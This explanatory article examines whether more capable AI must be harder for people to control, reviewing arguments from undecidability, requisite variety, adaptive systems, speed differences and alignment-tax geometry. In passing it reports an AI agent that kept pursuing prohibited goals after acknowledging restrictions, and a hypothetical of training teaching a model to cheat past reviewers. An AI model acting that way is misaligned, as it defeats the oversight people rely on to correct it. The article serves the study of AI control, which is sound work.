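# Capability and control in advanced AI: is there a necessary tradeoff?

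## The claim that capability and control conflict, and its denial

The capability-control tradeoff is the idea that developers can make an artificial intelligence (AI) system more powerful or keep it under firmer human control, but not both. If this is right, a system that people can reliably stop and correct will do less than one they cannot, and a company that insists on control will fall behind a rival that does not. The idea dates back to at least 1960. Opponents hold that a system need not become harder to control as it grows, provided that engineers build it from bounded parts that people can check. Part of the disagreement arises because writers use "capability" and "control" to mean different things.

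### Capability, control, assurance and alignment

*Capability* is what a system can do when it runs without restrictions. *Control* is the ability of authorised people to direct, limit, correct and stop the system, whatever its own tendencies. A car shows two ways they can relate. If the car can reach 180 km/h, a limiter that cuts the fuel at 90 km/h gives someone control over its speed but halves the maximum. Brakes also give control, but they don't lower the car's top speed, and a careful driver can go faster with good brakes than with bad ones.

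Better brakes let a driver go faster and still stop in time. A car at speed v travels vt metres during the driver's reaction time t, then another v²/(2a) metres while the brakes slow it at rate a. If a driver can see 60 metres of road and reacts in one second, brakes that slow the car by 7 metres per second every second allow a speed of about 82 km/h. Worn brakes that slow it by only 2 allow about 49 km/h. The engine is the same in both cases, but the better brakes give the car more *usable capability*, the part of a system's capability that its operators can responsibly use.

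*Assurance* is justified confidence, based on proof, testing or operating record, that a system will stay within stated limits. For a car's brakes, it comes from inspections and from all the times they have worked before. Without it, a careful driver has to drive as if the brakes were bad, even when they work well.

*Alignment* is a system's tendency to pursue what its developers or users intend. A self-driving car has tendencies that an ordinary car mostly lacks. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a passenger who orders a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit" control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under "implicit" control, it pulls over at the first safe opportunity. Under "aligned" control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under "delegated" control,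 it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout. In this last case the passenger has no control in the sense defined above, because the car is making the decisions, though the gym may well be good for the passenger.

Alignment and control therefore overlap but are not the same. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, hold that alignment with the developers' objectives is sufficient for control but not necessary, because strong enough safety measures might contain an unaligned system. But whether alignment is sufficient depends on what the developers want. If a carmaker wanted its cars to look after passengers' health even against their orders, a car that did so would be aligned with its maker and would still drive past the rest stop.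 Uuk and colleagues add that users can lose some control when a model refuses their instructions because of its alignment training.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, argue that developers should test for control separately. They define a controllable system as one that people can interrupt, override, redirect and constrain while it runs, and that keeps its ordinary usefulness when nobody intervenes. They gave 900 high-risk tasks, each with an explicit restriction or control condition, to an AI agent (a program that plans and uses software tools by itself) running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The agent continued along the forbidden path in 63% of the tasks, and two kinds of add-on safeguard reduced that only to 58% and 59%. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction and then kept working towards the prohibited goal. However, the restrictions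 were text in task prompts that the researchers had written using known techniques for tricking models. The result therefore shows how well the agent obeyed written limits, but not whether an operator could have cut it off from outside.

"Control" has other senses in the literature too. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo treat generality, capability and control as three quantities. By control they mean an AI system's control over its environment and itself, which is nearly the opposite of human control over the system. "AI control" also names a narrower research programme on how to deploy possibly untrustworthy models without letting them do serious harm.

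### Wiener's sentence and Yampolskiy's pair

An early statement of the conflict appears in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener compared the owner of an intelligent machine to a slave owner, who wants his slave to be both intelligent enough to help and subservient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote. He gave the example of a clever Greek philosopher who is enslaved by a less intelligent Roman but in practice dominates his master's actions. As machines grew more efficient, he thought, they would come closer to dominating people.

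Read strictly, the sentence rules out only a machine that is both completely intelligent and completely obedient. It still allows for one that is very intelligent and very obedient. Much of the article is about speed. Machines act faster than people, so a person may understand what a machine was doing only after it has finished, too late for an off switch to help much, just as a car may hit the wall before the driver can respond. In the braking example, a driver with the same good brakes who needs three seconds to react instead of one must slow from 82 km/h to 53 to stop in the same distance. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no information about the position of his body.

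Wiener's evidence came from learning machines. After 10 to 20 hours of training, the checkers programs of the time could beat the person who had programmed them, and Wiener concluded that they had escaped their makers' completely effective control. In the vocabulary above, the programmer had lost something more specific, the ability to foresee the machine's moves. He could still switch it off or rewrite it, and in checkers a delay in doing so would do no harm.

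Yampolskiy (2016) generalized this idea in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*. He proposed capability and control as a new example of a conjugate pair, two requirements that can each be satisfied only at the expense of the other. The more generally intelligent and capable an entity is, he wrote, "the less likely it is to be predictable, controllable, or verifiable".

His models came from physics and logic. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle puts a floor under the combined spread of a particle's position and momentum, Δx·Δp ≥ ħ/2, where ħ is a constant of nature, so that a smaller spread in one forces a larger spread in the other. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it, and with axioms that a machine could list, must leave some statements neither proved nor refuted. Both are theorems, and Heisenberg's even gives the rate of exchange. Yampolskiy's pair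 is a proposal. He attached no measure to capability or to control and no bound to their combination, and "less likely" describes a tendency. (His later supporting case draws on impossibility results from several fields.)

In a 2020 work, Yampolskiy also put the point in both a harder and a softer form. He wrote that "unrestricted intelligence can't be controlled and restricted intelligence can't outperform", but he allowed for an equilibrium at which people give up some capability for some control and get a system that is still very beneficial and carries only limited risk. The softer form treats the conflict as a tradeoff that people can choose whether to accept, rather than an absolute limit.

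### Drexler's denial

AI researchers often divide methods for controlling a superintelligence (an AI system far beyond human ability) into two groups. Capability control restricts what the system can do, for instance by confining it or adding an off switch. Motivational control is meant to make the system disinclined to cause harm. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure, in which case long-term control would depend on motivational control, or alignment.

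In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of twenty-seven of his articles, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that the "apparent dilemma—limit capability or rely on alignment—dissolves." He expects trustworthy results to come from how people divide work among many AI systems, giving them opposed roles as competitors, critics and monitors, rather than from the reliability of each one. On this view, the tools that guard a system can be as capable as the system itself.

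The denial is conditional. Drexler grants that a system which persistently pursued unbounded goals would tend to acquire resources and preserve itself, perhaps by getting around its constraints, but he argues that high capability does not require building such a system. He also considers deceptive alignment (a system only appearing to share its developers' aims) and human misuse real risks, and treats them as problems of engineering and governance. He does not estimate in the synthesis how much extra time and computing the structure would require or how much performance it would lose, so a reader could accept the whole argument and still expect these burdens to be large.

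### Three readings of the claim

People who say that capability and control conflict may mean any of three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The *necessity claim* is that more capability necessarily means less control. It is false as a statement about every possible system, as one of Yampolskiy's own examples shows. He grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe can be verified at the level of its source code and is fully controllable. A program that never loses at tic-tac-toe is more capable than one that moves at random, and no harder to stop. The serious version of the claim is therefore about general intelligence, above all about systems well beyond human ability, which nobody can yet examine. Establishing the claim for those systems would require a proof, and a single sound counterexample would refute it.

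The more modest *present-cost claim* is that control with today's methods reduces capability somewhat. Researchers can settle this for each method by measurement. Li and colleagues accept that a badly designed control layer can block harmless actions, refuse too often, call on people unnecessarily and leave an agent too little room to act. Researchers call the capability, compute or time that developers lose in making a system aligned or safe the *alignment tax*. The tax is negative if the process makes the system more capable.

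The *scaling claim* is that the effort needed to control a system grows faster than the system does. Wiener had a similar worry when he wrote that human understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance. Uuk and colleagues note that whether safety measures are sufficient depends on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any measures could be sufficient for highly capable systems.

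The scaling claim concerns how fast the work of checking a system grows with its size, which depends on how the parts connect. An inspector who checks each part once makes 10 checks for 10 parts and 100 checks for 100 parts. If the inspector must check every pair of parts for harmful interactions, the number rises from 45 to 4,950, so a system ten times the size needs 110 times the work. If each part can be on or off and every combination matters, 10 parts give 1,024 cases and 100 parts give about 10³⁰, too many to test one by one.

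Evidence for one reading need not support another. If safety training lowers a model's test scores by 5%, that supports the present-cost claim but barely supports the necessity claim, since a method developed next year may not lower scores at all. A safeguard that costs nothing on a chatbot is weak evidence that control will stay affordable for a system a thousand times larger. The scaling claim could also be true while the necessity claim is false. Control would then be possible at every level of capability but, past some level, too expensive for anyone to use. For a developer short of time and money, this might have the same practical effect as control being impossible.

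### The Pareto frontier

The *Pareto frontier*, an idea from economics, helps distinguish these claims. It is the set of designs for which raising either capability or control means lowering the other.

Suppose a firm must choose between two AI bookkeepers (the figures are invented). Without restrictions, design A completes 90 of 100 test jobs and design B completes 80. The firm also runs trials in which supervisors send orders to stop or correct the work. With A, 60 of 100 orders take effect in time, and with B, 95 do. Neither design is better on both measures, so if no others exist, both lie on the frontier and the firm faces a real tradeoff. Choosing B over A means 35 more effective orders but 10 fewer completed jobs. Then an engineer develops design C, which completes 90 jobs and on which 95 orders take effect. A and B are no longer on the frontier, and a firm that had been using A can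 switch to C and gain control without completing fewer jobs.

How much use a firm gets from a system also depends on the firm's own standards. If, before C arrived, a firm would run a bookkeeper only when at least 90 in 100 orders to it took effect, the firm would have got 80 jobs out of B and no use out of A. A is the more capable system, but it fell short of that standard.

The present-cost claim is about the designs available today, which may include only A and B. The necessity claim is that, of all the designs anyone could ever build, none like C exists above some level of capability. The scaling claim is about how much labour and computing it takes to keep 95 orders in 100 effective as the jobs get larger, which a comparison of jobs and orders leaves out.

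## Arguments that greater capability must weaken control

Nobody can examine every possible AI design, so people who think greater capability must weaken control have to argue from general principles. Some of their arguments come from the theory of computation and cybernetics. Others start from how learned systems adapt, or how slowly people think compared with machines.

### Unpredictability and undecidability

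If you could foresee every move of a stronger chess player, you could play those moves yourself and would be just as strong. So nobody can fully predict a system that is much better than they are at its task. If control requires prediction, nobody can control such a system either.

The premise that control requires prediction is doubtful. Wiener's checkers programmer could still switch off the machine that beat him. An owner can also know the limits of a program's behaviour without predicting its next move. For example, a chess program that beats everyone still makes only legal moves.

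Some writers set a stricter standard. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. By that definition, no rider has complete control of a horse. Yampolskiy describes a paradox about machines that do exactly as they are told. If such a machine is given the order "Disobey!", it can obey only by disobeying, and disobeying carries out the order. The paradox shows that no machine can carry out every possible order, as does an order to open and close a valve at the same instant. Neither example limits an operator's ability to stop the machine, because "stop" is not a contradictory order.

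Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, offer a proof. It rests on the *halting problem*, the problem of working out whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no single method can answer this correctly for every program and every input. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harmful programs would provide such a method:

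1. Suppose that someone has written a checker called Harm. Give it any program and any input, and it always answers correctly, in finite time, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where T can harm nobody, and then runs a routine that does harm people.
3. HaltHarm gets to the harmful routine only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T stops on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
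4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. If the checker answers "harmful", T stops. If it answers "harmless", T never stops.
5. These steps work for every T and every I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can solve it, the checker cannot exist.

For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To judge HaltHarm, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742.

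Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a program if it would do harm and allowing it otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program on any input, and conclude that nobody can compute a strategy for containing a superintelligence.

But an engineer could refuse to run HaltHarm without settling Goldbach's conjecture, because the program contains a route to a harmful routine whether or not T ever stops. The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not a cautious checker that never passes a harmful program and sometimes blocks a harmless one. Using a cautious checker would mean losing the useful work that the blocked programs would have done, and the proof does not establish how much that would be.

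The proof also has little to do with intelligence. An ordinary laptop could run any program if it had enough memory, and Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. The halting problem applies in full to any system that can run any program, and making the system more intelligent does not make the problem less solvable. The result therefore cannot by itself show that control weakens as capability rises.

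People can also settle particular cases without a general method. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. When they wrote, the record for programs with five working states was 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other programs of that size remained unresolved. In 2024 volunteers in the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, finished the analysis and proved that the record could not be beaten.

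### Programs whose limits can be proved

Engineers also don't have to accept an arbitrary program and can choose one they know how to check. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They note that engineers already use formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, for safety-critical work such as train scheduling. They reject it for superintelligence, arguing that a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change would need an unrestricted programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. Their proof does not cover this claim about what useful work requires.

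In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the impossibility result and propose a way to build systems that it doesn't rule out. They begin with Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every question about programs' behaviour whose answer is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others. The theorem is about arbitrary programs, as Yampolskiy also grants, so particular programs can still be proven to have a property. Melo and colleagues would start from a finite set of models and operations with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which gives an infinite family of systems that all have the property.

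A simple neural network, for instance, performs a fixed number of steps and then stops, and so does a combination of two such networks run one after the other. In principle, someone could test the network on every input, but an input of 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible values, which is too many to test. Melo and colleagues therefore add a judge, a program that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The combined system can then release only outputs that the judge accepts, whatever the network computes.

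Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the method has drawbacks. The judge takes time to run, the default answers may make the system less accurate, and somebody has to write down what counts as acceptable. Another problem arises when a developer runs a language model in a loop as an agent. The judge approves each output separately, which does not guarantee that a long series of them is acceptable, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues restore the guarantee that the agent stops by forcing it to do so after a set number of steps, and they concede that this reduces what it can do over time.

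Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that a general AI will not stay fixed. He grants that an algorithm can check one finite system at one moment, though perhaps not in any reasonable time. But he proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system that rewrites itself, whether a property verified now will still hold after the next rewrite. A verification can remain valid only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, and he counts such a system as narrow. He also argues that using a second AI as supervisor would not help, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be general and would need its own supervisor.

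The words "for every such system" limit this result, as they did the earlier one. A developer can require a proof of safety before a system adopts any rewrite. A simple program can check a proof it could never have found, so the supervisor need not be as capable as the system it supervises. Gumbau Mezquita calls such arrangements sacrifices, because they reduce the system's freedom to change, the speed of its checks or the exactness of the guarantee. The loss from requiring proofs depends on how many improvements the system can prove safe. A system that can prove 70 of its 100 proposed improvements safe loses the other 30, while one that can prove none cannot adopt any. The theorem does not predict how many a particular system could prove safe.

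### Requisite variety

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby published his law of requisite variety in 1956. Under this law, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the variety of disturbances it has to counter. Suppose the sun heats a greenhouse by 1 to 6 degrees and a fan has three settings, which remove 1, 2 or 3 degrees. The table shows how many degrees above its target temperature the greenhouse ends up, with negative numbers meaning it is below the target.

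| Heat from the sun | Fan removes 1 | Fan removes 2 | Fan removes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Each column contains six different numbers, so a fan left at one setting passes on all the variation in the weather. A gardener who changes the setting can hit the target on only three of the six kinds of day. To keep the greenhouse as steady as possible, she can reduce the six results to two, 0 on the cooler days and 3 on the hotter ones. In general, the number of different results is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, here 6/3 = 2. To hold one temperature in all six kinds of weather, she needs at least six settings.

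The argument about AI is similar. A more capable system can do more different things, but the people overseeing it have a limited range of responses, so as its capability grows, they will fail to control more of its behaviour. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) accordingly includes requisite variety among the requirements for being in control of AI. It also points out that people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence.

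But the gardener can also hang a blind that keeps out all heat beyond 3 degrees. The weather varies as much as before, but only three disturbances reach the greenhouse, and the three fan settings can cancel them all. Developers can do the same by narrowing the interface through which a system acts. A program allowed to send any 20-character message made from 26 letters and a space has about 4 × 10²⁸ possible messages. If it may only approve an invoice, reject it or refer it to a person, its supervisor has to prepare for three actions.

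Restricting a system's outputs can make it less capable, depending on the job. A chess program limited to legal moves plays just as well, but a medical adviser limited to "yes", "no" and "see a doctor" would lose most of its value.

The arithmetic also has an exception. It assumes that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different results. An off switch breaks that assumption because an AI bookkeeper that is switched off in time ends up stopped, whatever it was about to do. One response can therefore deal with any number of disturbances, provided that stopping is acceptable. Stopping is not acceptable for a system that is landing an aircraft, so the law still applies fully in that case.

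### Systems that adapt to their controls

Learned systems may do something like look for gaps in the controls placed on them. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues that deep neural networks are *complex adaptive systems*, in which many interacting parts adjust to their surroundings and to each other. Such systems often resist attempts to control them or respond in unexpected ways. He concludes that the usual tools of engineering are not enough to make AI safe, because they do not deal with this behavior.

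Road traffic is one of his examples. Suppose a city widens a road so that it can carry 6,000 cars an hour instead of 4,000. If 2,000 people who used to take the train now drive, the road is as crowded as before. The planners correctly calculated the road's new capacity but treated the number of drivers as fixed.

Steinhardt doubts two standard engineering remedies. *Modularity* means dividing a system into parts that affect each other only through known connections. He thinks interactions and feedback make this almost impossible in a complex adaptive system, and points to the United States government, whose separate branches have found ways to use power beyond their original scope. *Redundancy* means having several parts that can do the same job. Engineers value it because the system survives the loss of one part, but it also makes unwanted behaviour harder to remove. Neural networks often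 learn several copies of the same function, so disabling one copy may not end the behaviour.

Training can also make a safeguard less effective. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model cheats on 100 tasks, and reviewers can detect 90 of these cheats but miss 10 of a subtler kind. The developers train the model with penalties for every cheat the reviewers find. Afterwards, the model cheats once in the detectable way and 30 times in the subtle way. Total cheating has fallen by more than two thirds, but the reviewers now catch 1 cheat in 31 instead of 9 in 10, so a developer who relied on the old detection rate would badly underestimate how much cheating remains. Steinhardt recommends starting with high-quality oversight so that a model never practises getting cheats past weak reviewers.

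His examples do not establish that control must fail. Most describe a single intervention, whereas a real regulator can watch the result and try again. The planners in the traffic example could add a toll and adjust it until the queues disappeared. The American example shows that the separation of powers is imperfect, but does not compare it with a government that never separated them. Some parts of an AI system also do not need to learn. A model may adapt to a rule that limits its payments to $100, but if a fixed program enforces the rule, training the model does not change that program. To exceed the limit, the model would have to find a flaw in the program or a way around it.

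Steinhardt recommends using a greater diversity of models, training them to have limited aims, and considering not building some systems at all. The last two give up capability on purpose.

### Differences in speed

In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people could not keep meaningful control of a superintelligence. He counts control as meaningful only if people can understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

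He gives three reasons why human control would fail. People would face an opponent that is faster and better at strategy, so they would lose whatever restrictions they began with. Even if the system were perfectly aligned, its speed and complexity would make human control impossible or meaningless. Competition would also push developers to delegate more and more decisions to AI.

Aguirre illustrates the problem by imagining a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of the company she runs. If she spends an hour reading a report, 50 hours pass for her staff, more than a normal working week. A year at the company feels to her like about seven days. Clark (2025) describes in *Import AI 435* how the company learns to work around her. Employees who want the company to do well will stop waiting for her, so this can happen without anyone rebelling.

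But a slow chief executive still has some power if the bank will not release money without her signature. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) develops this reply. A required approval delays a fast agent as long as a slow one, and the fast agent has less idle time to absorb the wait. New knowledge of the physical world also has to come from experiments, which take time. If a crop needs 90 days to ripen, an agent that thinks 50 times faster still waits 90 days for the harvest.

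A drawback of this reply is that waiting for approval slows a faster agent proportionally more. Suppose a job takes a person 10 hours of work and 10 hours of waiting for approval. Skipping the approval cuts the total from 20 hours to 10. An agent that works 50 times faster needs only 12 minutes for the work but still waits 10 hours, so approval makes its job 51 times as long. Approval still works as a control, but a competitor gains far more by dropping it when the agent is faster, which is the pressure to delegate that Aguirre describes.

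This approach also works only if the agent cannot bypass it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* concedes that its proposed limits would not stop an agent that bypassed them and acted before anyone could respond. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) says that researchers are actively looking for constraints that hold however intelligent a system becomes, but that no solution has been demonstrated for a superintelligence.

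Aguirre's first reason also assumes that the system would be an opponent. Drexler denies that high capability requires building a system with goals that would make it one. Aguirre's second reason does not need this assumption, but it depends on how strictly one reads his five conditions. People might still be able to shut down a system even if they could not understand most of what it does. Aguirre allows that formally verified systems, developed with extreme care and expanded gradually, might in theory lead to controlled superintelligence, but he thinks this approach would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

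### The capability-control gap as an equation

Aguirre thinks that developers are much closer to building superintelligence than to being able to control it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write this kind of worry as an equation:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. The difference G is the *capability-control gap*. If capability grows faster than control, G increases.

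That conclusion follows from the meaning of subtraction and contains no information about AI. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise call such results consequences of the notation, not evidence that capability is outpacing control. They also have no common scale for the two quantities, and without one the gap can move in either direction depending on the units. Suppose capability rises from 10 to 20 and control from 8 to 15. The gap widens from 2 to 5. If control is measured in units half as large, it rises from 16 to 30 and the gap goes from −6 to −10. Control now seems to be pulling further ahead, although only the units have changed.

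Even if capability and control were measured on a common scale, the gap between them could widen while safeguards still had plenty of margin, or stay constant in a system that was never safe. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore prefer separate requirements for separate kinds of failure, because improvements elsewhere could hide a missing safeguard in a total score.

Their paper also compares two times that a firm could measure: the time between important changes to a system and the time needed to assess each change and respond to it. A firm that changes its system every 30 days and needs 45 days for each assessment makes 12 changes in 360 days but assesses only 8. It can run the other 4 unassessed, wait and release only 8, or pay for a second team of assessors and release all 12.

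### Which reading each argument supports

The undecidability argument is meant to show that more capability necessarily means less control. If its premises about useful AI are right, it establishes this for one kind of control, which is exact certification, in advance, of systems that may run or turn into any program. For systems subject to a cautious checker, the argument supports only the claim that control currently means giving up some capability, namely whatever the checker wrongly blocks.

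The law of requisite variety supports the scaling claim, that the effort of control grows faster than the system, if the number of behaviours that need different responses grows faster than the system's useful output. A narrow interface can prevent that growth. If the number of responses available to the controller cannot grow, as with a single human operator, the law would support the necessity claim for any task that needs a wide interface and cannot be interrupted.

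Steinhardt's argument also applies mainly to the scaling claim, because developers would have to recheck their safeguards each time the system adapted to them. Following his advice to limit what models aim for would also mean giving up some capability now.

Aguirre tries to show that the necessity claim holds for superintelligence. But he makes an allowance for verified systems, which weakens his position to a scaling claim, that control would be possible but would take more care and time than competing developers are willing to give. The gap equation currently supports none of the three claims, though it could express the scaling claim if someone found a common measure for its two terms.

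## The conditions under which a tradeoff exists

Whether a developer must give up capability to gain control depends on which designs are available, how much risk the developer will accept and what its rivals do. The basic condition comes from elementary optimisation theory.

### A limit that binds

Write C(x) for the capability of a design x and R(x) for its risk, for instance the number of harmful errors it makes that nobody catches. The developer wants the most capable design whose risk stays within a limit r:

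maximise C(x) subject to R(x) ≤ r

Lowering r means demanding more control. This can't raise the maximum capability, because every design that meets the stricter limit also met the looser one. The maximum stays the same if the best design under the looser limit also meets the stricter one. A limit reduces capability only when it *binds*, meaning that the developer would pick a more capable design if the limit were looser.

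Suppose an AI bookkeeper works for x hours between a supervisor's checks. Each check interrupts it, but errors left uncorrected for too long spoil later jobs. With invented figures, it completes 20x − x² jobs a week and makes x errors that nobody catches. It completes the most jobs, 100 a week, when the supervisor checks its work every 10 hours.

| Limit on errors | Best hours between checks | Jobs completed | Price of control (jobs per error) |
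|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 96 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 75 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 36 | 16 |

The last column is the *Lagrange multiplier*, the rate at which the maximum falls as the limit tightens. Where the limit binds, the multiplier equals C′(x)/R′(x), the extra capability per extra unit of risk, which here is 20 − 2x. It is zero where the limit does not bind. At a limit of 5 errors, the firm gives up jobs at a rate of 10 for each error it removes. If the limit tightens to 4, the firm loses 11 jobs, because the rate rises from 10 to 12.

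The amount of capability that a limit takes away depends on the designs available now. If an engineer writes a program that catches half of the errors, the bookkeeper can work 10 hours between checks and still make only 5 errors that nobody catches, so the limit of 5 no longer reduces the work done. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper about systems that improve themselves, measures the tradeoff with an average instead, dividing the capability a system has gained by its accumulated drift away from alignment. If a system's score rises from 60 to 72 while its drift reaches 0.3, the ratio is 40 points per unit of drift. But the last few points may have added much more drift than the first few, so the average is a poor guide to whether the developer should go further.

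A limit can also start to constrain development as systems improve. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose systems carry no risk of disaster until they pass a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. Suppose the threshold rises at 40% of the firms' top speed, and the firms start 6 months of top-speed progress below it. They can develop at top speed for 10 months without risk, so a study of only that period would find no conflict between safety and speed. After that, they have to slow down by 60% to stay safe.

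### When control raises usable capability

The argument so far compares stricter limits with looser ones. It does not show that control always reduces capability or leaves it unchanged, because often a regulator, an insurer or a customer sets the limit, and the developer decides how much control to build in to meet it.

Suppose a hospital will use a diagnostic system only if doctors can overrule it in time in at least 99 of 100 trials. One system scores 90 on a test of diagnosis, but doctors overrule it in time in only 93 trials. The developer adds safeguards that lower the score to 85 and raise the number of successful trials to 99. Although the safeguards reduced the system's capability by 5 points, they raised its usable capability at this hospital from 0 to 85, because the hospital will now use it.

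This is consistent with the optimisation argument. If the hospital began to demand 100 successful trials out of 100, usable capability could only fall or stay the same. The gain came from improving the system's control while the hospital's demand remained fixed.

The gain also has limits. Once a system passes the threshold, further safeguards that lower its score to 80 bring the hospital no benefit under this rule. If the hospital had a harmless use for the 90-point system, such as giving students practice, that system's usable capability would be above 0 and the safeguards would add less. Most importantly, somebody has to enforce the threshold, because a hospital that ignored it would choose the system that scores 90.

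### Young's geometry of the alignment tax

Researchers usually calculate the alignment tax by subtraction. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for example, defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A developer can calculate this difference only once safety training is finished. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a way to estimate the tax before training from the model's internal workings.

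At each layer, a language model turns text into a list of numbers, often thousands of them. The list marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. Young assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space, an assumption researchers call the *linear representation hypothesis*. Moving the point in one direction might make the model more likely to refuse a harmful request, and moving it in another might make the model better at arithmetic.

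Young defines the *alignment tax rate*, τ, as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability subspace, the set of all combinations of the capability directions. If the capability directions lie in the floor of a room and the safety direction is a stick of length 1 with one end on the floor, the projection is the shadow the stick casts under a lamp directly overhead. When the stick makes an angle α with the floor, τ = cos²α.

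Safety training can move a model's representations by at most a distance B, because developers penalise training that takes the model too far from its original behaviour. A change that leaves every capability alone must be perpendicular to all the capability directions. The safety direction has length 1, and τ is the fraction of its squared length that lies in the space spanned by the capability directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the part perpendicular to that space has length √(1 − τ), so the largest safety gain without any change in capability is B√(1 − τ).

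| Angle between safety and capability | Tax rate τ | Largest safety gain with capability unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | B |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87B |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.5B |

One problem is that squaring discards the sign. With a single capability, Young's formula for the Pareto frontier is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

where ΔS is the change in safety and ΔC the change in capability. Take B = 1. At 60°, the largest possible safety gain is 1, and it comes with a capability *gain* of 0.5, because the two directions partly agree. At 120°, the tax rate is again 0.25, but the same safety gain comes with a capability loss of 0.5. Young writes that when the angle is close to 0°, safety costs capability almost one for one. By the formula, that happens close to 180°, and near 0° both rise together. Young does allow for a negative tax elsewhere in the paper, but a developer who knew only the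 tax rate could not tell whether safety training would help or harm the model's capability.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that in highly capable systems, changes that raise capability generally lower safety, which in Young's picture means angles above 90°. It argues that capability comes from learning broad patterns, while safety consists of sharp exceptions to them. The argument is a proof sketch, and its premise is doubtful because capability also involves sharp exceptions. For example, a model that has mastered English has learned that the past tense of "go" is "went", not "goed".

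Young also expects that as models grow, the tax on arithmetic and translation will shrink towards zero, while the tax on chemistry and persuasive writing will level off above zero. Part of the tax arises because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so even unrelated directions can't all be at right angles. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so 100 capabilities unrelated to safety add about 0.1 to the tax rate in a model with 1,000 dimensions, but only 0.01 in one with 10,000. If the number of such capabilities also grows tenfold, the addition stays at 0.1. The rest of the tax comes from capabilities that are related to safety in the training data, and a larger model does not reduce it.

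Researchers could test these predictions by calculating a tax rate for each task, carrying out the safety training and checking whether the tasks with the highest rates suffer most. They could also measure each task's tax in a family of models of increasing size. If the tax on arithmetic stopped falling, or the tax on chemistry vanished, Young would be wrong about those tasks. But a failed prediction would not show which part of the theory was wrong, since the linear assumption might be the mistake. Young adds that the theory covers only small changes to a model and its average behaviour, not the inputs that an attacker would pick. It also takes the safety direction as given, so a low tax is not reassuring if that direction measures the wrong thing. Several earlier experiments fit the theory, but Young does not count them as evidence, because any theory with an adjustable angle would fit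 them too.

### Shared resources

Even when the safety and capability directions are at right angles, gains in both use the same budget B. With B = 1, a change that raises capability by 0.6 can raise safety by at most 0.8.

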